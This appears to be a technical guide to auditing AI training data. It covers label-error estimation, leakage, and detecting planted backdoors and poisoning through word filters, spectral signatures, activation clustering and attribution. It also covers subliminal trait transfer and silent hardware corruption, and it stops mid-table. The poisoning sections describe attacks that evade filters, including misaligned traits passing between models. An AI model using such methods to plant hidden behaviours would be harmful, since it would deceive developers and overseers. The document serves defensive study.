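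In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets, then showed all or a sample of the flagged examples to crowd workers. Five workers reviewed each example, and it counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with its label. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches, with 2.9% in the IMDB film reviews. These are lower bounds because the workers did not check unflagged examples.

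The workers confirmed only 51% of the flags on average, ranging from 15% for MNIST to 90% for a set of audio clips. A developer who deleted all the flagged examples without checking them would therefore lose a lot of good data, probably including the unusual cases a model can learn most from.

Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. This assumption fails when sarcastic reviews are mislabeled more often than other reviews, or when a supplier deliberately mislabels only the examples containing a certain phrase. The method suits the labels that developers use to filter documents by quality or toxicity, but it does not apply directly to free text. A response such as "The answer is Lima" is not one of a short list of classes, so it has to be checked by a person or against a trusted reference work.

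### What a sample of 1,000 shows

Suppose the geography model's fine-tuning set contains 100,000 questions and answers. An assessor draws 1,000 at random, looks each one up in an atlas and finds 34 wrong answers. The estimated error rate *p* is 34/1,000, or 3.4%. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 1,000 and *z* = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the interval is about 2.4% to 4.7%, so the whole set probably contains between 2,400 and 4,700 wrong answers.

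This range allows for the luck of the draw and nothing else. It takes for granted that the checker never errs, which *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image labels, had the good sense to test. Its annotator also judged 30 images whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but passed 29% of the wrong ones. If *f*w is the share of correct labels called wrong, and *f*c the share of wrong labels called correct, the corrected rate is

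(*p* − *f*w) / (1 − *f*w − *f*c)

If the checker is this lenient, the geography estimate rises from 3.4% to about 4.8% (0.034/0.71), which is above the top of the Wilson interval. The correction is rough because the 29% miss rate is based on only about 14 wrong labels. Still, an assessor can estimate how many errors the checker misses with little effort by adding a few dozen known errors to the sample.

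Reviewers should also define what counts as an error before they start counting. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), an expert checked 200 random labels and counted only those that were certainly wrong. This rule is defensible, but it gives a lower figure than one that also counts doubtful labels.

A single overall rate can hide one bad supplier. Suppose the 34 errors came from three contractors like this:

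| Contractor | Share of the data | Examples in the sample | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| B | 25% | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| C | 5% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Contractor C's work is clearly much worse, but with 50 examples the 95% interval for its error rate runs from 19% to 44%. If the assessor instead draws 333 examples from each contractor and again finds that 30% of C's are wrong, the interval narrows to about 25% to 35%. To get the overall error rate, the assessor multiplies each contractor's rate by its share of the data and adds the results (0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%). In this example, the overall estimate loses almost no precision.

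Sampling works well for faults that are spread through the data. If someone had planted 50 poisoned examples among the 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 60% of the time, so looking for them requires the targeted searches described in the next section.

### Duplicates and leaked test items

Exact duplicates are easy to count, since identical items have identical hashes. Finding near-duplicates, which differ in formatting or a few words, requires a measure of similarity and a cut-off. A strict cut-off misses reworded copies, while a loose one removes separate documents that share a template. Comparing every pair would take far too long in a large corpus. *Locality-sensitive hashing* avoids most of these comparisons by giving similar items the same code with high probability, so that a program only compares items that share a code. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection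 of phishing websites, used it to drop every test page that too closely resembled a training page.

A model can score well on a test item that leaked into its training data by remembering it. For the geography model, a clean accuracy of 0.88 would mean little if most of the test questions had also been in the training set. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* found that a simple random split of MalVis, a collection of malware images, left 14.2% of the test images identical to a training image. In Malimg, an older collection, about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set.

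Data can leak between training and test sets even when the items don't look alike. If recordings of one patient appear in both sets, a model may learn to recognise the patient. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series, and reports that 82.8% either gave cause for concern about leakage or lacked the information to rule it out. Most of these, 65 datasets, lacked the provenance information needed to tell. The other 41 had a documented shared source or an identical series on both sides of the split.

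None of these audits covers a language model's training text, so their percentages should not be applied to it. Equivalent figures for leading language models are mostly unavailable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

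### Coverage, freshness and machine-generated text

To measure coverage, an assessor counts the examples by language, subject or region and compares the counts with the intended use. The counts would immediately show an imbalance such as 5,000 questions about France and three about Tuvalu in the geography data. But the assessor also needs a target for each count, and for a general-purpose model nobody can say what share of the questions should be about Tuvalu. Automatic tagging also gets some languages and subjects wrong, and a category with plenty of examples may just repeat the same few facts.

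The date when data was collected can mislead about how current it is, because a page collected in 2026 may contain text from 2010. A more direct check is to compare the training data with the requests that the system now receives, and to watch for falling accuracy. NSA guidance calls a change in the data a system receives *data drift*, and offers a rule of thumb for telling it from an attack: drift is gradual, while tampering is more likely to be abrupt. This rule is not very reliable, because one of the guidance's own examples of drift, a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt, and a patient attacker could tamper with data gradually.

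For machine-generated text, the best evidence is a record of which system wrote it and why. *Homeopathic Learning* showed with its number lists that inspecting the text is a poor substitute. NSA also recommends *content credentials*, which are signed data about a file's origin that stay with the file, but text without them could have come from any person or system.

Where records are missing, an assessor can run a classifier that guesses whether a machine wrote each document. The share it flags, *q*, is not the share of machine-written text, because classifiers err in both directions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* gives a correction for the equivalent problem with labels:

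(*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here TPR is the share of machine-written documents that the classifier catches, and FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of human-written documents it wrongly flags. With 12% flagged, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the estimate is 9.3%. The correction is unreliable when the classifier is weak. In one part of the label audit, TPR and FPR were only 0.06 apart, and the researchers marked the result as unstable. With a gap that small, an error of one percentage point in *q* moves the estimate by about 17 points. Both rates also have to be measured on text like the corpus in question, with machine-written documents from the same sort of machines, which keep changing.

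### Standards and published documentation

A *datasheet*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a set of written answers about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. It is useful for recording facts that no program could recover from the files, such as the instructions that annotators received. However, the dataset's makers usually write the datasheet themselves, and including a claim in it does not test whether the claim is true.

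Formal standards go into more detail about measurement. Part 2 of the international 5259 series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines a model of data quality and measures for it, and gives guidance on reporting them. SGS, a certification company, describes part 3 as general requirements, which an organisation can adapt, for establishing, maintaining and continually improving data quality. Other parts cover governance, training data and visualisation (ISO/IEC, 2025). Certification to part 3 is evidence that a company manages its data in an orderly way, but it doesn't give an error rate for any particular dataset.

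CISA's announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (22 May 2025) recommends the NSA guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Much of that guidance is sensible record-keeping. It advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data or model is free from "known compromised data", though such a certificate covers only what the supplier has already found. The guidance also acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data at web scale.

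The NSA suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and in *Homeopathic Learning* count against this advice. More clean data may still dilute ordinary errors, but a developer should not rely on it against an attacker.

Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 transparency indicators, 20 of them about how the developer acquired and processed its data and what the data contains. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The average score was 40.69 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from stricter indicators, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that its researchers made several of them harder to meet. But some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report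 2026* (2026) also reports a decline in transparency during 2025, probably based on the same index.

Scores varied widely around the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee good records either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. A high score shows only that a company discloses a lot, and it could in principle document a poor dataset thoroughly. Anyone assessing a downloaded model should expect to leave many fields of the provenance record blank, and should report those blanks in the system characterisation.

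## Searching the training data for planted material

A random sample of 1,000 examples gives a fair idea of how many answers in a dataset are wrong, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor. Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, in a corpus of 100 million. The probability that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is

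1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)ⁿ

A sample of 100,000 documents has about a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1.2 million documents. One person spending a minute on each would need around ten years of full-time work, and would also have to recognise the poisoned documents. A reader who recognises only half of them would need to read 2.4 million for the same chance of finding one. Fine-tuning sets are far easier to search. If 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 1,200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

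Software can go through the whole corpus, but somebody has to decide what it should look for.

### Filters that read the text

One simple filter counts how often each word occurs and compares the counts with those in a trusted dataset of the same kind. If "quartz" occurs in 100 questions in a geography dataset and only one in a clean set of the same size, the ratio of 100 stands out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried such a filter on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". It caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. They also prompted a language model to look for suspicious themes and judge each example. The model caught every poisoned example too, but flagged 6% of the clean ones.

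Word counts are much less useful when the attacker uses ordinary words. In a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, a judge given a description of the attack caught all the poisoned examples, while the word filter missed them.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a large corpus than in these tests. Draganov and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3.6% for the word filter and 7.8% for the judge on their own clean data. In a corpus of 100 million documents, the word filter would flag about 3.6 million clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Nobody could read them all to find the poison, but the developer could discard them unread, losing some good text.

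Rules can be stricter for code because programmers have catalogued many unsafe patterns. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep, a tool that matches source code against such patterns, on Python examples in which vulnerable code replaced secure code that did the same job. Semgrep missed some of the vulnerable examples and flagged some safe ones. The attack had no trigger, so counting odd words in the task descriptions would not have helped.

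### Outliers in the activations

A model trained on the suspect data offers evidence that the text does not, because poisoned examples may produce different activations from clean ones even when they read normally. Tran and colleagues introduced a method called *spectral signatures* for finding such examples in image datasets. Improta gives the steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, run every example through it, and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers.
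2. Centre the activations by subtracting the average list from each one.
3. Find the top singular vector *v*, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Project each centred list *a* onto *v* and square the result, so that the score is (*a* · *v*)².
5. Treat the highest-scoring examples as suspects.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the geography data has five examples, one of them poisoned. The average is (12, 12) and the top singular vector is (0.6, 0.8).

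| Example | Activations | Centred | Projection on *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | (2, 7) | (−10, −5) | −10 | 100 |
| Kenya | (10, 1) | (−2, −11) | −10 | 100 |
| Japan | (8, 15) | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | (16, 9) | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| "Quartz ledger:" Ecuador | (24, 28) | (12, 16) | 20 | 400 |

The poisoned example scores four times as high as any other. The method works here because the poison is the largest source of variation in the data. If a few hundred of the geography questions were in Portuguese, *v* might well point towards Portuguese instead, and the method would flag those questions. Source code varies in more ways than images do, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi extended the method to use several singular vectors for code.

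The scores also don't determine how many examples to remove. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which concerns medical images, converts each score to a rank within its class and uses the top tenth as one of its signals, although a clean dataset also has a top tenth.

*Activation clustering* uses the same recordings, usually from the last hidden layer. The assessor compresses each list to a few numbers (ten in the medical-imaging study) and uses the k-means algorithm to divide the examples into two groups. K-means places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The assessor treats the smaller group as suspect, on the theory that the model reaches the attacker's answer by a different internal route.

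K-means splits a class into two groups even when every example is clean. The medical-imaging study therefore flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class. This rule reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them, so the researchers also ran the method on data with no poison. Anyone using the method on a language model should run the same test.

Both methods require a trained model and run every example through it once. This takes little compute for a fine-tuning set. For pretraining data, a developer would probably train a small trial model first. The smallest models that Souly and colleagues trained learned the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents, so a trial model might learn something that simple, but it could fail to learn a behaviour that only larger models learn well.

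The evidence on language models is thin and mostly discouraging. Improta applied both methods to three code models that had learned from the vulnerable Python, and neither method separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The models were small and the dataset had only 1,610 pairs of descriptions and code, but the reason for the failure is likely to apply more widely. These methods work best when a trigger gives the poisoned examples something unusual in common, and these examples had no trigger.

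### Tracing an output back to its examples

*Training-data attribution* traces something the model did back to the training examples responsible. Suppose a tester has seen the geography model answer "Quito" after "Quartz ledger:". The tester computes the *gradient* of the model's loss on that answer, which shows how a small change to each weight would make the answer more or less likely, then computes the loss gradient for every training example. If an example's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the answer's, training on that example made the suspicious answer more likely.

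Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested two main versions of this comparison. GradCos takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An *influence function* also allows for the fact that the loss is more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others:

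influence of *z* = ∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*q*)

Here *z* is the training example, *q* the suspicious output, ∇*L* the gradient of the loss, and *H* a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the final weights. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it, in this case with a method called EK-FAC.

Attribution takes a lot of compute. Calculating a gradient for every example takes about as much as training on the whole dataset once more, and any work on *H* adds to that. The results may also be misleading, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples.

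*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports the best result on a planted backdoor. The researchers took 5,000 instructions, added the prefix "TY" to 5% of them and altered the sentiment of the corresponding answers. They fine-tuned three language models on the full set, then used outputs that showed the backdoor to search for the poisoned examples. The paper's own method, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, reached nearly 100% precision. Other gradient methods did consistently badly, apparently because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. But with 5% of the examples poisoned, a person reading 100 at random would almost certainly have seen some. Finding 250 poisoned documents among 100 million would be much harder.

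Attribution also requires someone to discover the bad output first, so it is less useful for a first search than for investigating an incident or removing the rest of an attacker's examples after a tester has found the trigger.

### Responses that appear nowhere in the corpus

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn a response that its training corpus doesn't contain, so a developer who fears a particular response can't rule it out by searching the corpus for it. The researchers intended a benign use, in which the owner of a dataset plants a secret in it and later tests whether someone else's model was trained on the data.

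The secret was a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one, five or ten random tokens. The researchers left both out of the corpus and instead planted passages optimised so that training on them would change the weights in much the same way as training on the secret. These passages made up 0.003% of the tokens in the main experiments, and according to the abstract, the method requires less than 0.005%. The researchers then trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens.

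To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. Because the response is random and the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, a model that never saw the planted passages has a 20 in 49,136 chance of passing this check for each token. The chance of passing it for all five tokens of a response is (20/49,136)⁵, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. With four secrets of five tokens each, the largest model predicted enough of the tokens this way that the probability of a coincidence was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

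The planted passages made no significant difference to the models' scores on common benchmarks, and further training on a billion clean tokens did not remove the secret. The amount of poison again mattered more than its share of the corpus. With twice as much clean text and the same amount of poison, the 360-million-weight model still ranked 25% of the response tokens among its top 20 predictions, and with four times as much clean text, the figure fell only to 20%.

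The experiment shows that an exact search for a feared response can find nothing even though the model has learned it. It is weaker evidence against other ways of inspecting the data. The planted passages look like word salad, and a standard quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every one of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the passages inconspicuous, and they leave stealthier versions to future work. The full response is absent, but the sample passages in the paper repeat short fragments of the secret, so a search for fragments might have found something. The secrets were also meaningless strings, and the researchers did not test a harmful action or put the models through a developer's usual later training.

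### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. This is an example of *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues published the main results in *Nature* in April 2026 (summarised in Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). They prompted GPT-4.1 to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and had this "teacher" produce only numbers. They then trained a "student" on the numbers and asked about its preferences. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

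Code also passed on the preference. Another student model became misaligned and produced harmful outputs after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. The researchers also acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple trait.

Researchers partly understand why the two models should match. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem covers only one tiny step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will survive a full training run.

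A reader has little chance of noticing the signal, because the only visible trace is a slightly different choice of a few numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more or less likely each token became when the teacher had the trait. On average, five tokens in each number sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference when the trait was a love of owls, and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious responses.

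Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that this is a stable way to transmit behaviour. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute than training all the weights. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak or absent when the rank was very low or very high, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

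This is reassuring for developers who train all of a model's weights, but much less so for the many companies that adapt models with LoRA. Ordinary prose may also transmit traits more readily than numbers do. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports passing a preference for tigers to the 8-billion-weight version through paraphrases of ordinary instruction data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a preference for dolphins or eagles paraphrased 1,000 sentences per experiment, and a language model scored the paraphrases for faithfulness so that the researchers could discard poor ones. The preference transferred even when the original sentences insulted the animal.

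### Testing defences against hidden traits

Draganov and colleagues ran the most thorough test of data filters against this kind of transfer. Their teacher models answered general questions briefly while favouring Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the researchers removed every answer with a detectable reference to the favourite. Unlike the number lists, the remaining answers transferred preferences between model families, from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

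No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows the percentage of 50 questions on which GPT-4.1 mini named the favourite after training on the data left by each defence.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random (control) | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequencies, with a clean version for comparison | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
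| Judge that knows the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Classifier trained on real poisoned examples | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |

With 50 questions, a difference of ten points could easily be chance. Paraphrasing had a larger effect than the paper's "marginal reductions" suggests, at least for this model and three of the four targets. In GPT-4.1 itself the effect was smaller, and mentions of Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%.

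Parts of the test were unfair to the defences. The judge was the same model the researchers had used to clean the answers, so it had already passed nearly everything it saw. Spectral signatures and activation clustering were applied to a separate model's numerical summary of each text, rather than to the activations of a model trained on the data. These two methods also look for a poisoned minority, but the datasets in the main experiments were entirely poisoned. A supplier who provides a whole dataset would create much the same situation, so the result is still relevant, but it is weak evidence of how the defences would handle a few poisoned examples in a clean set.

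The effect depended on the share of poisoned data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Mixing in answers from other sources may therefore weaken a hidden preference, but it is poor protection against a backdoor.

Attribution should have an advantage because it does not depend on what the text means. Weckbecker and colleagues tested it on number lists, using three models and three animals per model. They ranked the data by its estimated contribution to the preference for the animal, then trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. A score of 1 meant that these two students differed as much as a fully trained student and the original model. When they ranked individual tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30.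 When they ranked whole examples, which is how a developer would normally filter, its score was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. They found no consistent explanation for the differences, and they had specified which animal to look for.

A developer can also change the training instead of the data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on five models. The penalty was strong during the first pass through the data and faded to zero by the end. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions to maths problems raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points, and the penalty cut the rise to 0.9 points. On average, the models improved at maths by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0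 without it, although Llama 3 lost 7.3 points of its improvement. Paraphrasing the data was less reliable, and traits still came through in many of the combinations tested.

This penalty works without knowing the trait, although Egan and colleagues say that all existing defences require that knowledge. Their own method can help identify the trait. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets that one teacher model generated for different tasks, then compare the changes in the weights. Skills vary from task to task, while a trait of the teacher should appear in every update to about the same degree. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance. If a maths skill has an average of 10 and a variance of 25, it scores 0.4, whereas a faint trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1 scores 10. When the researchers amplified the resulting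 direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. The calculation always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to check what that direction does.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that need few resources and run them on all the data, then use the more demanding ones on data that is small or already suspect. As with wrong labels, the developer can estimate what each check misses by first adding known cases to a copy of the data. Here, the known cases are harmless examples with triggers.

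1. Run quality filters, duplicate removal and code scanners over everything. A quality filter would probably have removed the junk passages in *Winter Soldier*.
2. Compare word and phrase counts with a trusted dataset, separately for each supplier or source. "Quartz ledger:" might disappear in the total and still be obvious in one contractor's batch.
3. Have a language model judge every fine-tuning example against the list of behaviours that would do most harm. For pretraining text, start with sources that outsiders can edit.
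4. For text that another AI system wrote, find out which model wrote it and test that model for unwanted traits. If it shares a base with the model in training, consider a different teacher or a penalty on drift.
5. Fine-tune a trial model on the full mixture, then run spectral signatures and activation clustering on its activations. Run both on a clean dataset too, and investigate only what stands out by comparison.
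6. Keep the exact data and the final weights. If a tester later finds a suspicious output, attribution can then narrow the search to particular examples, and the provenance record will show who supplied them.

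## Finding hardware faults that corrupt training

A faulty chip can miscalculate during training and give a model the wrong weights, even if the data is clean. Developers train large models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours at this scale. Most such failures stop the job or raise an error, so engineers learn of them immediately. In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong results without stopping the job or raising an error, so training continues with those results.

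### Wrong answers without an error signal

Defects in a chip's circuits include *stuck-at faults*, which hold one point in a circuit at 0 or 1 whatever the input, and delay defects, which slow a signal so much that the chip reads the wrong value (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, *LLM-PRISM*, 2026). In both cases the circuit still produces a number, which the program uses like any other. Some defects escape the manufacturer's tests, and others develop as the chip wears out.

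Error-correcting memory does not catch these mistakes. It stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, which show whether a stored bit has changed. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that the usual kind corrects one wrong bit, detects two, and can miss three or more. But if a faulty circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory stores a 7 with the right extra bits for 7. Nothing has changed in storage, so there is no error to detect. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data-centre GPU down to individual logic gates, likewise blames faults in logic that the chip's protections do not cover. (People can also induce memory errors deliberately on some GPUs, and NVIDIA advises owners to turn on error-correcting memory where the GPU supports it.)

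Engineers classify faults by how long they last:

- A *transient* fault happens once, for example when radiation strikes the chip. Repeating the calculation gives the right answer.
- A *permanent* fault is always there, but it causes an error only when a calculation uses the damaged circuit and needs a value the circuit can't produce.
- An *intermittent* fault comes and goes with temperature, voltage, workload or data.

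Altenbernd and colleagues describe corruption from radiation as comparatively rare on Earth. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of defective GPUs in production training, found that corruption often began later in a GPU's life because of ageing. The corruption also depended heavily on the data, so a GPU could pass general stress tests and then fail on particular training inputs.

### One flipped bit

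The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Much training uses *bfloat16*, a format that stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent *E* and seven for a fraction *F*. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128)

The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the number becomes 2¹²⁷.

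| Correct number | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 4.0 | Top exponent bit | About 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 1.0 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | Sign bit | −1.0 |
| 1.0 | Lowest fraction bit | About 1.008 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. With the exponent bits numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same amount, provided the result is still an ordinary finite number. Small numbers have more zeros among their high exponent bits, so a random flip is more likely to enlarge them. This is a problem for training because gradients are mostly small.

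To test how flipping individual bits affects training, Altenbernd and colleagues trained a model of 60 million weights for 1,000 steps. In about one step in ten, they flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to some of the model's matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent, not in the sign or fraction bits, had a measurable effect on the final loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces.

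### How often operators find corruption

Few figures have been published, and they count only corruption that was detected. *SDCs in the Wild*, from July 2026, reports that a diagnosis system at ByteDance handled 40 production incidents. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, from February 2026, classifies the unexpected interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 of them, or 5.5%, compared with 155 from faults in the GPUs' main memory. The 37 probably include some software problems. Investigating the 37 often took engineers a lot of manual work, whereas automation could detect and remove servers that reported errors in their GPU connections.

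According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports that Meta's cases made up 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions.

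Meta's figures give a rate of one detected event per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a company using 1,000 GPUs for 30 days would have about an 18% chance of at least one event. This estimate is rough because a defective GPU can corrupt job after job, while a healthy one causes no trouble for years. A small developer that rents a defective machine could see many more events than the average suggests.

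### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy machine. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. The healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

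The researchers first tested individual computations. After each main block of a 16-layer model, they compared the two machines' outputs and replaced the faulty machine's values with the correct ones, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines produced wrong values in this test. The worst got about 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of computation, while several got fewer than one in a billion wrong. In one machine's worst forward computation, the average error was 1,120 times the correct value.

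They then compared the gradients at each step of the *optimiser*, the part of the program that uses gradients to update the weights, and reset the weights after every step. The errors looked much milder in this test. At worst, the difference was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and on 12 machines it never exceeded 2%.

Finally, they let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of pretraining a model with about 8 billion weights. The loss was almost identical on the healthy and faulty machines, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights also drifted quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault introduces a small difference, which training itself then amplifies. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*,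 another study on real faulty hardware, supports this explanation. It found that the impact of a fault correlated strongly with how stable the training was.

Hardware faults can change the course of training without making the model worse. The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the 90 models trained on faulty machines were about as accurate as those trained on a healthy one, and their answers differed from the healthy machine's about as much as they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But one faulty machine produced two models with an accuracy of zero, on tasks where the healthy machine's models scored 90.8% and 87.5%. In at least one of these runs, the loss had spiked near the end, leaving no time to recover. Models from two other faulty machines gave exactly the same answers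 as the healthy machine's models on all six tasks, so a normal result is poor evidence that a machine is sound.

These experiments have the advantage of using real faults, but the researchers could not choose where the faults occurred. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty machine, whereas a large run would normally have one bad machine among many good ones. Finally, close observation slowed the machines, which seems to have made the faults less frequent.

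### Thousands of simulated faults

Researchers can control the fault in a simulation. Tyagi and colleagues injected stuck-at faults into the detailed design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They kept only faults that would get past the chip's own protections, then reproduced the patterns while training the 124-million-weight and 355-million-weight versions of GPT-2, an older language model. One of the 16 GPUs in each run was faulty from a chosen step onwards, and the chance of an error at each step ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

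The team completed 7,664 training runs. Clean runs differed from one another by up to 1% in perplexity, so the researchers counted a model as changed only if its perplexity differed from the clean value by more than that. The results for the smaller model depended heavily on the number format:

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 of them exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
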